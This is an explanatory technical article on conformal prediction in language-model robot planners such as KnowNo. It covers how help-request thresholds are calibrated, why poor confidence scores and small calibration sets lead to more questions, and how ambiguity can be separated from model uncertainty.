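# Help-request rates and the quality of confidence scores in conformal robot planners

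## How does a conformal robot planner decide when to ask for help?

A conformal robot planner is a control system in which a language model scores several possible next actions for a robot, a statistical rule removes those that score too low, and the robot asks a person for help if more than one remains. The rule is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's rough uncertainty estimates into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. The method guarantees a minimum success rate but doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, which depends heavily on how good the model's scores are.

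A conformal robot planner is built around a language-model planner, which is a language model that chooses the robot's next action from an instruction and a text description of the scene. Asking for help can address two weaknesses of language-model planners. They can produce a wrong plan with high confidence, and the instructions people give them often leave things out. For example, if a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, "Place the bowl in the microwave" could refer to either, and microwaving the metal one may start a fire. Earlier planners either never asked for help or relied on carefully tuned prompts to decide when to ask, and neither approach let the user set a success rate.

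In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to this problem in a system they named KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". The robot goes ahead if only one action meets the cutoff and requests help if several do. A September 2026 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, still describes the rule this way.

### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

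The planner must score each possible action before it can apply a cutoff. The obvious score is the probability the language model gives to the sentence describing the action, but this depends on the wording as well as the action. It is the product of the probabilities of all the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer sentence tends to score worse just for being long. Different sentences can also describe the same action, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it", and the probability is then split between them.

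KnowNo avoids both problems by prompting the model twice. The first prompt contains the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and the model replies with four candidate actions that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order and labels the five A to E. It then shows the model this list in a second prompt and asks for a single letter. The confidence scores are the probabilities of each of the five letters being the next token, which add up to 1.

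One prompt that Ren and colleagues reproduce describes a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi on a counter above two drawers, with the instruction to put the Coke in the drawer. The model suggested four actions: pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. A fifth option covers any action the model didn't list. If that option passes the confidence cutoff and is the right answer, the person names the missing action and the robot continues with it.

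### Setting the threshold

These scores are not reliable on their own. A model might assign 0.9 to actions that are right only 60% of the time, and nothing in the two prompts would show this. KnowNo therefore checks the scores against a calibration set of N example scenarios in which a person has marked the right action. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with a single decision. The user also picks a success target, 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the user will accept.

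The calibration then runs as follows, with f(x)_y for the confidence score of action y in scenario x.

1. For each calibration scenario, look up the score the model gave to the *right* action and subtract it from 1. The result, 1 − f(x)_y, is the nonconformity score. It is close to 0 if the model strongly favoured the right action and close to 1 if the model all but dismissed it.
2. Sort the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N quantile. The half-brackets mean "round up", so this is simply the score in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ of the sorted list. Call it q̂.
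3. In any new scenario, keep every candidate action that scores at least 1 − q̂.

The number 1 − q̂ is the threshold, and the actions that reach it form the prediction set. With 400 scenarios and a success target of 85%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341. Leaving ties aside, 341 of the 400 right actions score at or above the threshold and 59 fall below it. (In practice Ren and colleagues calibrate at a slightly stricter level, to allow for bad luck in drawing a finite calibration set.)

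For example, suppose the model gave the right action scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.56, 0.39, 0.21 and 0.07 in nine calibration scenarios. Subtracting each score from 1 gives nonconformity scores of 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.44, 0.61, 0.79 and 0.93. For a success target of 80%, the position in this list is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth number is 0.79, so the threshold is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

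That happens to be the threshold in the microwave example that Ren and colleagues presented at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. (Their diagram labels 0.21 the "quantile"; in the notation above it is 1 − q̂, and q̂ itself is 0.79.) The model's scores were:

| Candidate action | Confidence score | At least 0.21? |
|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | yes |
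| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | no |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | no |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person asks for the plastic one, and the robot continues.

The same paper has a second kitchen scene, with an apple, a dirty sponge and the instruction "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model gave a score of 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost, 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, and less to the other options. At a threshold of 0.21, only the apple option is included, so the robot acts without asking. At 0.20, the sponge option is included too, and the robot asks a question that most people would find rather silly.

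Because the five scores add up to 1, the threshold also limits how many actions the set can hold. At a threshold of 0.21 it can hold at most four, and above 0.5 at most one. A high threshold may leave the set empty. KnowNo asks for help whenever the set does not hold exactly one action, so it also asks when the set is empty, but then the person has no actions to choose from and can only stop the robot.

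### From coverage to task success

Coverage is the share of scenarios in which the prediction set contains the right action. Conformal prediction's claim that coverage will be at least 1 − ε in new scenarios rests on ranking. Suppose a new scenario from the same source is added to the nine calibration scenarios above. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains in its informal proof that the test case has no special status among the calibration cases. The new scenario's nonconformity score is therefore equally likely to land in any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The prediction set contains the right action exactly when that action's nonconformity score lands in one of the first eight places, so the chance of coverage is 8 in 10.

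In general, coverage is ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ divided by N+1, which can't be lower than 1 − ε. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the upper limit as 1 − ε + 1/(N+1) when there are no ties. With N = 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, coverage is 341/401, or 85.04%.

Coverage is a statement about sets, though, and the user wants the robot to do the right thing. The person closes the gap. For any single decision there are three possibilities:

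- The set contains only the right action. The robot executes it, correctly.
- The set contains the right action and others. The robot asks, the person picks the right one, and the robot executes it, correctly.
- The set does not contain the right action. Either a single wrong action survived and the robot carries it out without asking, or the robot asks and the person, finding nothing suitable, halts the operation.

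Only the last case is a failure, and calibration keeps its frequency at or below ε, so the task success rate is at least 1 − ε. For tasks with several decisions, Ren and colleagues extend the argument by calibrating on whole sequences. The two kinds of failure count equally toward ε, even though a robot microwaving a metal bowl is worse than a robot stopping.

The ranking argument holds whether or not the scores are any good. It needs only that the same scoring procedure runs on the old scenarios and the new one. If the model is badly overconfident, or gives right actions low scores, the calibration set shows the same defect and the threshold moves to compensate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. The sets then become random samples of the possible answers, large enough to contain the right one often enough. With five options and a target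 of 85%, these sets would need to contain 4.25 options on average. The robot would still succeed 85% of the time, but only because a person was making nearly all the choices.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A scenario includes the scene, the instruction and what the person privately wants. In one kitchen trial, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke, a Sprite and two possible drawers. KnowNo kept only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer, and did it without asking. The person did mean that, but the instruction didn't specify it, and Ren and colleagues attributed the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The rule compares scores with a threshold and does not detect ambiguity itself. The calibration set accounts for lucky and unlucky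 guesses in the proportions in which they occurred, and those proportions would no longer hold in a household where people mostly mean the middle drawer.

For the same reason, the guarantee is an average over scenarios. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, a robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding in 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used here tends to give hard groups too little coverage and easy groups too much.

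The person also has to answer truthfully and accurately. If people answer wrongly 5% of the time and the robot asks for help on two thirds of its decisions, the success rate would fall by up to about three percentage points, and the loss grows with the number of questions. Ren and colleagues leave human error out of the model and list it as future work.

The third assumption is that the robot can physically do whatever the planner chooses, and that the text description includes the objects that matter. This did not hold in KnowNo's own kitchen trials, where the low-level skills worked only about 86% of the time and task success fell short of planning success. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call the assumption unrealistic and build a planner without it. Its candidate options describe the predicted outcomes of movements that the robot's control policy has proposed,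 plus a "none of the above". If "none of the above" is the only option left after filtering, the robot asks the person for a physical correction that it can learn from, rather than for a clarification. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) departs further from KnowNo. It studies models that produce robot actions directly, and sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure just as a misunderstood instruction does.

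The method still works when a scenario has more than one right action, although the argument above also assumed only one for simplicity. If the instruction is "Bring me a cola" and both Coke and Pepsi will do, KnowNo calibrates on whichever acceptable action the model scores higher.

### Help rate and set size

Two numbers describe the burden on the person. The help rate is the share of decisions on which the robot asks for help, or the share of whole tasks with at least one question, which is larger when tasks have several steps. The average set size is the mean number of actions in the prediction set, and it better reflects how much the person has to sort through.

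Average set size and help rate often rise and fall together, but a robot with a smaller average set size can ask for help more often. For example, if a robot faces ten decisions and ends up with one option in five of them and all five options in the other five, its average set size is 3 and its help rate is 50%. A robot left with exactly two options every time has an average set size of 2 and a help rate of 100%.

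Milder versions of this appear in KnowNo's results, obtained with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, and a success target of 85%. In simulated tabletop tasks with vague directions ("next to the green bowl"), the average set held 2.23 actions and the robot asked for help 69% of the time. With vague quantities ("a few blocks"), the average set was slightly smaller, at 2.17, but the robot asked 79% of the time. In the kitchen tasks, switching to a version of PaLM-2L fine-tuned to follow instructions cut the average set from 2.22 actions to 1.86 but left the help rate at 67%. The fine-tuned model mostly eliminated sets of three or four actions, but the robot still asks for help when a set holds two.

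Ren and colleagues show that their procedure, KnowNo, gives the smallest average set size of any method with the same coverage, provided the confidence scores are the true probabilities. This result does not establish that the robot asks for help as rarely as possible, even with perfect scores. They suggest that future work could instead maximise the number of sets that contain exactly one action.

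## Why do poorer confidence scores lead to more requests?

Ren and colleagues tested the same rule on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with two language models, using a success target of 85% for both. The robot asked for help on 67% of tasks with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and the average prediction set grew from 2.22 actions to 2.50. The planning success rate was 87% with both models. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of which actions they labelled. Because KnowNo shuffles the options, the right action often had a letter that GPT-3.5 underrated, and the robot had to ask for help more often to maintain the success guarantee.

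### How a few bad scores lower the threshold

The threshold is always one of the right-action scores from the calibration set. Its position, counting up from the lowest score, is (N+1)ε rounded down. (This is the same score as before, counted from the other end of the list.) With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, it is the 60th-lowest score, and raising all 340 scores above it to 0.99 would not change the threshold. The threshold depends on how the model scores the right action in the scenarios it handles worst.

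In a new scenario, call the highest confidence score s₁, the second-highest s₂ and the threshold t. The robot acts alone only if the top action reaches the threshold and the runner-up does not. It asks in every other case, so

help rate = P(s₂ ≥ t) + P(s₁ < t).

The first term covers sets with two or more actions, and the second covers empty sets. The two cases can't happen together, because s₂ is never larger than s₁. When the threshold is low, nearly all requests come from sets with two or more actions.

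Suppose two scorers, A and B, each go through 19 calibration scenarios with a success target of 90%. Each scorer's threshold is its second-lowest right-action score, because (19 + 1) × 0.10 = 2. In a new scenario, both scorers give the same five scores: 0.70, 0.15, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Two lowest right-action scores | 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| Threshold | 0.08 | 0.30 |
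| Scores kept in the new scenario | 0.70 and 0.15 | 0.70 |
| What the robot does | asks | acts |

Although the scorers do not differ on the new scenario, scorer A leads to a question here because it gave the right action a very low score in two other scenarios. The rule has to allow for this happening again. The scenarios where it will happen cannot be identified in advance, so the rule keeps low-scoring candidates in every scenario.

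The five scores add up to 1. Under scorer A, the robot is certain to act alone only when the top score is above 0.92, because every other score must then be below 0.08. If the top score is 0.68 or less, the other four add up to at least 0.32, so at least one of them must reach 0.08 and the robot has to ask. Under scorer B, the robot never asks when the top score is above 0.70.

There are therefore two ways to reduce requests. One is to increase the lowest right-action scores, which raises the threshold. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try this in *Introspective Planning* by having the model reason before it scores. The other is to lower the runner-up's score. If the right action's score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in scenarios where it was already high, the threshold doesn't change, but no runner-up in those scenarios can score above 0.05.

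### Honest scores and useful scores

Confidence scores can be poorly calibrated, or they can discriminate poorly. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so actions scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right actions from wrong ones, both within a scenario and across scenarios. A scorer can have either property without the other, and the help rate depends on discrimination.

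A scorer that gives 0.2 to each of five shuffled options has perfect score calibration, because each option is right 20% of the time. But it is useless because it can't distinguish the right action from the others. Every right action scores 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2, every set contains all five actions, and the robot asks every time. A scorer that always gives 0.40 to the right action and 0.15 to each of the others has terrible score calibration, because actions scored 0.40 are right 100% of the time. But its threshold is 0.40, so every set contains only the right action and the robot never asks.

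A robot can rank the right action first in every scenario and still ask for help, because a single threshold applies to all scenarios. Suppose that in half of them the right action scores 0.30, the runner-up 0.28 and the other three actions 0.14 each. In the other half, the right action scores 0.65 and the runner-up 0.32. At a target of 85%, the threshold is 0.30. The robot acts alone in the first half, even though the top two actions are nearly tied. In the second half the right action leads by a wide margin, but the runner-up also exceeds the threshold, so the robot asks for help and its overall help rate is 50%.

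KnowNo's kitchen results give a rough idea of the size of this effect in practice. Ren and colleagues also tested a version that always carried out the top-scored action without asking, and its plans were right 62% of the time. To get from 62% to 87%, a robot has to ask on at least 25% of tasks, even if it asks only when its first choice is wrong. KnowNo asked on 67%. If the two sets of trials are comparable, the robot asked on 29% to 42% of tasks even though its first choice was right. Some of those questions were reasonable, because a first choice can be right by luck when the instruction is ambiguous. On the same figures, the first choice was wrong in 37% to 57% of the cases where the robot asked.

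### Rescaling the scores

If the help rate depends only on discrimination, correcting overconfidence might not change it. This is easy to prove for the simplest kind of correction, which applies the same strictly increasing function g, such as squaring, to every confidence score in every scenario.

1. The right-action scores in the calibration set stay in the same order, so the score in position ⌊(N+1)ε⌋ comes from the same scenario as before. The threshold changes from t to g(t).
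2. In a new scenario, an action with score s now has score g(s). Because g is strictly increasing, g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t.
3. Every prediction set therefore contains the same actions as before, and the robot asks in exactly the same scenarios.

In the example with scorer A, squaring turns the threshold of 0.08 into 0.0064 and the two top scores into 0.49 and 0.0225, so both still pass. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, state the general principle that the prediction sets depend only on the order in which the scoring function ranks the examples. Overconfidence therefore doesn't lead to more help requests if it changes every score by the same increasing function.

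Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence, divides the model's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each confidence score to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total for that scenario, so that the scores add up to 1 again. A temperature above 1 evens the scores out, and one below 1 sharpens them. Raising the scores to a power applies the same increasing function to all of them, which the proof covers. But the total differs between scenarios, so dividing by it can change the order of scores across scenarios, though never within one.

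Raising the temperature T can make a robot ask for help when it would otherwise have acted. Suppose the threshold comes from a calibration scenario in which the right action scored 0.40 and the other four scored 0.15 each. In a new scenario, the scores are 0.58, 0.36 and three of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.40, only the first action passes, so the robot acts. With T = 2, each score is replaced by its square root divided by the sum of the square roots in its scenario. The calibration score falls to 0.29, because the other four scores add a lot to that sum, while the top two scores in the new scenario become 0.43 and 0.34. If the same calibration scenario still supplies the threshold, both actions now pass and the robot asks for help. With some other scores, the same change in T would make the robot act instead of asking.

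In experiments, these effects mostly cancel out for the kind of score KnowNo uses. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) tested image classifiers with a coverage target of 90%. They measured the average set size before and after setting the temperature to the value that best calibrated the scores. They compared KnowNo's score with an alternative called adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds answers from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold.

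| Image dataset and classifier | Temperature | KnowNo's score, before → after | APS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 |

Every temperature is above 1, so all four classifiers were overconfident. Correcting this changed the average set size by less than a tenth of an answer under KnowNo's score, but made the average set considerably larger under APS. Dabah and Tirer attribute the APS result to softening the probabilities, which affects easy and hard images differently. Hard images determine the threshold, and their probabilities change little because they are already spread out. Typical images have one dominant answer, so softening lowers their running total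 more, and they need extra answers to reach the threshold.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with six calibration methods. For a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.8 to 3.6 percentage points, and the average APS set grew from 4.91 answers to 6.69. With KnowNo's score, the average set size changed only slightly, rising for one classifier (2.23 to 2.34) and falling for two others (1.88 to 1.83 and 1.68 to 1.65). They also tried a range of temperatures with this score and found that the sets were usually smallest near a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

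Both papers test image classifiers that choose among 100 or 1,000 answers, and both report average set size, which can change differently from the help rate. Their results don't rule out a benefit for a planner with five options. But together with the invariance proof, they give little reason to expect that better score calibration alone would greatly reduce help requests. A method that improves both score calibration and help rate has probably also improved discrimination.

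### Why the smallest sets don't mean the fewest questions

There is a best possible score for keeping sets small. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that among all rules with coverage of at least 1 − ε, the smallest average set comes from keeping every answer whose true conditional probability reaches a fixed threshold. The true conditional probability of an action is the chance that it is right given everything in the scenario description. The threshold is the value that gives coverage of exactly 1 − ε. (The proof assumes no ties at the threshold.)

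Putting action y into the set for scenario x raises coverage by the probability that x occurs and y is right. It also raises the average set size by the probability that x occurs. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the coverage gained per unit of added size, which is the conditional probability that y is right given x. The way to reach the coverage target with the smallest average set size is to add the pairs with the highest ratio first and stop when the target is met. The ratio at the stopping point is the threshold.

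For example, suppose two scenarios are equally common, one with actions whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with actions at 0.5 and 0.5. Including the 0.9 action first gives coverage of 0.45, and adding the two 0.5 actions raises it to 0.95. Under the best rule for a 95% target, the robot therefore acts in the clear scenario and asks for help in the ambiguous one.

Calibration is a much weaker requirement than matching the true conditional probabilities. A scorer that gives every option 0.2 is calibrated, but it ignores the scenario. The exact values don't matter, though, because by the invariance proof any increasing function of the true probabilities gives the same sets. A scorer only needs to put all scenario-action pairs in the right order. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models may come close to the true probabilities because their training rewards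 accurate next-token predictions. GPT-3.5's preference for certain option letters is a clear exception, since the options were in random order.

Minimizing the average set size doesn't necessarily minimize the number of questions, even with a perfect scorer. Each extra action adds one to the set size, but going from one action to two creates a question, while going from two to five adds no more. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the robot also needs the least human intervention, as Liang and colleagues take it to suggest.

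Vovk and colleagues give a small counterexample with one type of scenario, three possible answers whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a coverage target of 80%. The rule based on true probabilities always keeps the first two answers. Its coverage is exactly 80% and its set size is always 2, so a robot following it would always ask for help. Another rule keeps only the top answer 40% of the time and all three answers the other 60%. Its coverage is also 80% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1). Its average set size is larger, at 2.2, but the robot would ask only 60% of the time.

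The robot chooses at random in this example only because every scenario is identical. When scenarios differ, it can act in those with the highest top probability and list every option in the rest. Vovk and colleagues prove that rules that sort scenarios by top probability minimise the share of multi-answer sets. However, they are wary of using that share as the goal because it encourages "strategic behaviour". Once the robot is going to ask, the rule ignores even large differences between the remaining answers, so a person would have to read every option, however implausible.

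*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) compromises between the two aims by using a penalty equal to the probability of a set with more than one answer plus λ times the average set size. The second answer in a set adds 1 + λ to the penalty, and every other answer adds λ. For each answer in a scenario, the method finds the smallest weight on coverage that would justify including it, and uses that weight as the nonconformity score. Calibration then proceeds as usual, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The method reduces to KnowNo's rule when λ is very large, and when λ is 0 each set contains either the top answer or all of them. For values in between, sets tend to skip size two. At λ = 0.1, the set for the scenario from the two-scorer example (0.70, 0.15, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03) grows straight from one action to all five as the threshold loosens.

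They tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, using the answer-letter probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. KnowNo uses the same type of confidence score. All three rules below had 95% coverage.

| Rule applied to the same scores | Average set size | Sets with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo's rule | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Compromise | 2.48 | 58.7% |
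| λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% |

The compromise cut the share of multi-answer sets by almost nine percentage points, while the average set grew by only 0.05 answers. The model and its scores were identical, so some of the questions a KnowNo-style robot asks come from the rule rather than the scores. It is uncertain how well this carries over to robots, because exam questions have one right answer, whereas many robot instructions are ambiguous. A robot that acts alone more often on such instructions is sometimes guessing. The same mismatch affects methods that train a model to produce smaller sets.

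### When a good planner asks with nothing to offer

The second term in the help-rate formula, P(s₁ < t), covers empty sets, which are a problem for strong planners. With five options, the top score is always at least 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 or lower never produces an empty set. The threshold of 0.21 in KnowNo's microwave example is just high enough to produce one.

Empty prediction sets appear when the model's first choice is right more often than the success target requires. Without ties, coverage can't rise much above the target, so the sets have to leave out some right first choices. Suppose a planner always ranks the right action first, with scores that vary slightly between 0.98 and 0.999. At a target of 85% and with 400 calibration scenarios, the threshold is the 60th-lowest of these scores. In about 15% of new scenarios, the top score falls below the threshold and the set is empty.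 Under KnowNo's rule, the robot then asks for help, and the person can only stop it. The robot therefore fails about 15% of the time, although it would have succeeded every time without asking.

This also happens with real classifiers. Dabah and Tirer report that a ResNet34 classifier was right on 95.3% of the images in CIFAR-10, a simple dataset with ten categories. At a coverage target of 90%, its prediction sets held an average of 0.91 answers, so at least 9% of the sets must have been empty. A robot with those scores would ask for help at least 9% of the time and succeed about 90% of the time. If it always took the top answer instead, it would succeed 95.3% of the time without asking for help.

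The easiest solution is to raise the success target. Sadinle and colleagues point out that empty sets can be a sign that the user could afford a higher confidence level than the one they chose. They also describe two ways to remove empty sets at the original target:

- **Fill each empty set with the top-scored action.** The robot then acts without asking. Coverage can't fall, because adding an action never removes the right one.
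- **Lower the threshold to 1/K, where K is the number of options.** With five options this is 0.2, which the top score always reaches. Some sets that held one action may now hold two, which adds questions.

Filling an empty set leads to fewer questions, but it can hide real ambiguity. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the top two actions score 0.36 and 0.34. The set is empty, and if it is filled, the robot acts without asking, even though the two scores are nearly equal. At a threshold of 0.2, both actions enter the set and the robot asks which one the person wants. For a choice between a plastic bowl and a metal one, the extra questions are probably worth asking.

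Vovk and colleagues see empty sets more favourably. If two rules produce the same number of multi-answer sets, they prefer the one with more empty sets, and they note that unusually low support for every answer is a useful warning that the case is out of the ordinary. This view makes sense for a robot facing a strange scene, but less sense for the planner that always scores above 0.98, where an empty set reflects only a small dip in an already high score.

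Empty sets also affect how researchers count requests. Liang and colleagues have the robot request instructions whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one action, but their help rate counts only sets with more than one. The two counts match for a weak planner, but with a strong planner and a modest target, the published help rate could be close to zero even though the robot still regularly stops to ask.

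### The cost of a small calibration set

Some requests are unrelated to the quality of the scores. The guarantee of 1 − ε is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have collected, but a robot in use has only one. If its 400 scenarios happened to be easy, the right-action scores are unusually high, the threshold is too strict, and the robot misses its target for as long as it uses that threshold. Without a correction, nearly half of all calibration sets of this size lead to a missed target, and about one in a hundred gives coverage of roughly 81% or less. Coverage varies much more with small sets. The two-scorer example uses 19 scenarios and has a target of 90%, but about one set of that size in twelve gives coverage below 80%.

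Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter error rate, ε̂, chosen so that coverage reaches the user's target with 99% of possible calibration sets. If the threshold is the v-th lowest right-action score, coverage across random calibration sets follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1, with parameters N + 1 − v and v. They use the largest v for which this distribution gives at least a 99% probability that coverage is 1 − ε or higher.

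With N = 400 and a target of 85%, v is 44, because at 45 slightly more than 1% of calibration sets would miss the target. The threshold drops from the 60th-lowest right-action score to the 44th-lowest, and ε̂ is 44/401, or about 0.11. Average coverage rises to 89%, so a user who requests 85% success is asked as many questions as with an 89% target.

The number of extra questions depends on the scores. Lowering the threshold from t to t′ adds a question in every scenario where the runner-up's score falls between the two values. It also removes a question in every scenario where the top score falls between them, because a set that was empty now contains an action. If a model gives its runner-ups scores of 0.01, the number of questions will barely change. If many runner-ups score near the threshold, as in the rotten-apple scene, even a small shift can add unnecessary questions.

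More calibration data reduces this cost, but slowly:

| Calibration scenarios | Position of the threshold from the bottom | Error rate used for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7th | 0.07 |
| 400 | 44th | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 548th | 0.137 |

All three rows have a coverage target of 85% and an assurance of 99%. Labelling 4,000 single-decision scenarios would take about 15 hours at the pace Ren and colleagues report. The extra labelling would lower average coverage from 89% to about 86%, so the person would answer fewer questions for as long as the robot stayed in use. With only 100 scenarios, the robot would have to ask for help as if the user had demanded 93% coverage.

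## Which requests for help are unneeded?

A robot needs to ask for help when the instruction and the scene don't settle what the person wants. If it is told "Put the Coke in the drawer" and there are two drawers, one of which the person has in mind, it has to ask which one, because even a perfect model could not find the answer in the text. If it is told "Bring me the Coke" and there is a single Coke on the counter, a request for help is unneeded. Such a request comes from the model's own uncertainty, which a better model could remove.

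The confidence scores alone do not separate these cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, separate them for software agents by having a model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate the probability of each next action under each interpretation. They measure uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If p_k is the distribution under interpretation k and p̄ is the average of these distributions, then

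H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)] + average of H(p_k).

The term in brackets is the disagreement between interpretations, which only the user can settle. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the goal is fixed.

For example, suppose a robot is told "Fetch my mug" and gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two cupboards. If it has located the blue mug on the left and the white one on the right, but can't tell which mug the person means, the bracketed term is the full 1 bit and the robot should ask. If it hasn't located either mug, both interpretations give 0.5 to each cupboard, so the bracketed term is 0 and the robot should open a cupboard and look. The average scores are the same in both cases, so a KnowNo-style robot would treat them alike.

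Li and colleagues examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail service. They found that 10.9% concerned information on the user's side and the rest concerned facts about the outside world. The split is probably different for a kitchen robot, which has no booking database to consult. Li and colleagues call uncertainty about the user's side "aleatoric", a label that *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) criticises in earlier work. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, but asking the user a question reduces ambiguity.

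*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* credits Liang and colleagues with separating ambiguity from difficulty. Their evaluation separates the two by comparing the robot's requests for help with labels that mark which tasks are ambiguous, but they acknowledge that their method can't tell types of uncertainty apart.

### How few questions are enough?

Ambiguity sets a minimum help rate. Suppose a share π of tasks have two equally likely meanings, the robot asks for help on a share h of all tasks, and the user accepts an error rate of ε.

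1. Even if every question goes to an ambiguous task, the robot acts alone on ambiguous tasks that make up at least π − h of the total.
2. It can only guess on these, and half of its guesses are wrong, so it fails on at least (π − h)/2 of all tasks.
3. The success target requires (π − h)/2 ≤ ε, which gives h ≥ π − 2ε.

With π = 0.6 and ε = 0.15, the help rate must be at least 0.30. This minimum doesn't depend on the confidence scores, so a better language model cannot lower it. Mistakes on clear tasks raise it because they use up part of the error allowance. The stricter calibration that KnowNo uses with 400 scenarios also raises it, to about 0.38, because it lowers the average error rate to 0.11.

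The floor also depends on the kind of ambiguity. If each ambiguous task has four equally likely meanings, for example because "near the bowl" could mean any of its four sides, three guesses in four are wrong and the floor rises to 0.40. If one meaning is right 80% of the time, the robot could always choose it without asking for help and fail on 12% of all tasks.

At the floor of 0.30, the robot guesses on half of the ambiguous tasks and gets half of those wrong. The guarantee permits this, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the two meanings' scores add up to 1 in every ambiguous task, with the higher score spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.55, and the higher-scored meaning is right only half the time. If the right actions in clear tasks all score well above this range, the threshold for an 85% target is 0.475. The lower score reaches that threshold in half of the ambiguous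 tasks, so the robot asks for help with those. It acts alone on the rest because of a slight difference in scores that carries no information about which meaning is right.

A user who doesn't want any guessing needs a robot that asks for help on every ambiguous task, which is 0.60 of all tasks. Help rates of 0.30 and 0.60 can therefore both be free of unneeded requests. At a help rate h above 0.60, the robot must be asking about clear instructions in at least h − 0.60 of all tasks.

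In one test by Ren and colleagues, every instruction was ambiguous because it didn't say which of the robot's two arms to use. If the two arms were equally likely to be right, the floor on the help rate for an 85% success target was 70%. The robot asked for help on 92% of tasks, and its plans succeeded on 84%. It acted alone on 8%, so at least half of its failures came after it had asked, when the right action was not among the options. Asking more often than the floor did not raise the success rate above the target.

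### Ambiguities that don't need a question

When a Coke and a Pepsi are on the counter, someone who says "Bring me that soda" wants a particular can, while someone who says "Bring me a cola" will accept either. The two requests can produce the same scores. For the second request, KnowNo's guarantee requires only one acceptable action in the prediction set, but if both colas pass the threshold, the robot still asks which one to bring, even though the person gains little from the question.

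The choice of calibration score affects how often a robot asks for unneeded help. KnowNo calibrates on the highest-scoring acceptable action, while Yuan and colleagues use the lowest-scoring one, so their prediction set tends to include every acceptable action and the robot doesn't guess at an unstated preference. This makes sense when the user asks for "that soda", but it makes an unneeded question more likely when the user asks for "a cola" and any cola would do.

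Liang and colleagues instead had the model score whole sets of options on whether they contained all the valid options and no others. They hoped this would handle ambiguous tasks better than treating the options as mutually exclusive, but the resulting prediction sets were very conservative. Even a perfect version would mark both Coke and Pepsi as valid for the two instructions above, and deciding whether to ask for help would still require knowing whether the person cares which one arrives.

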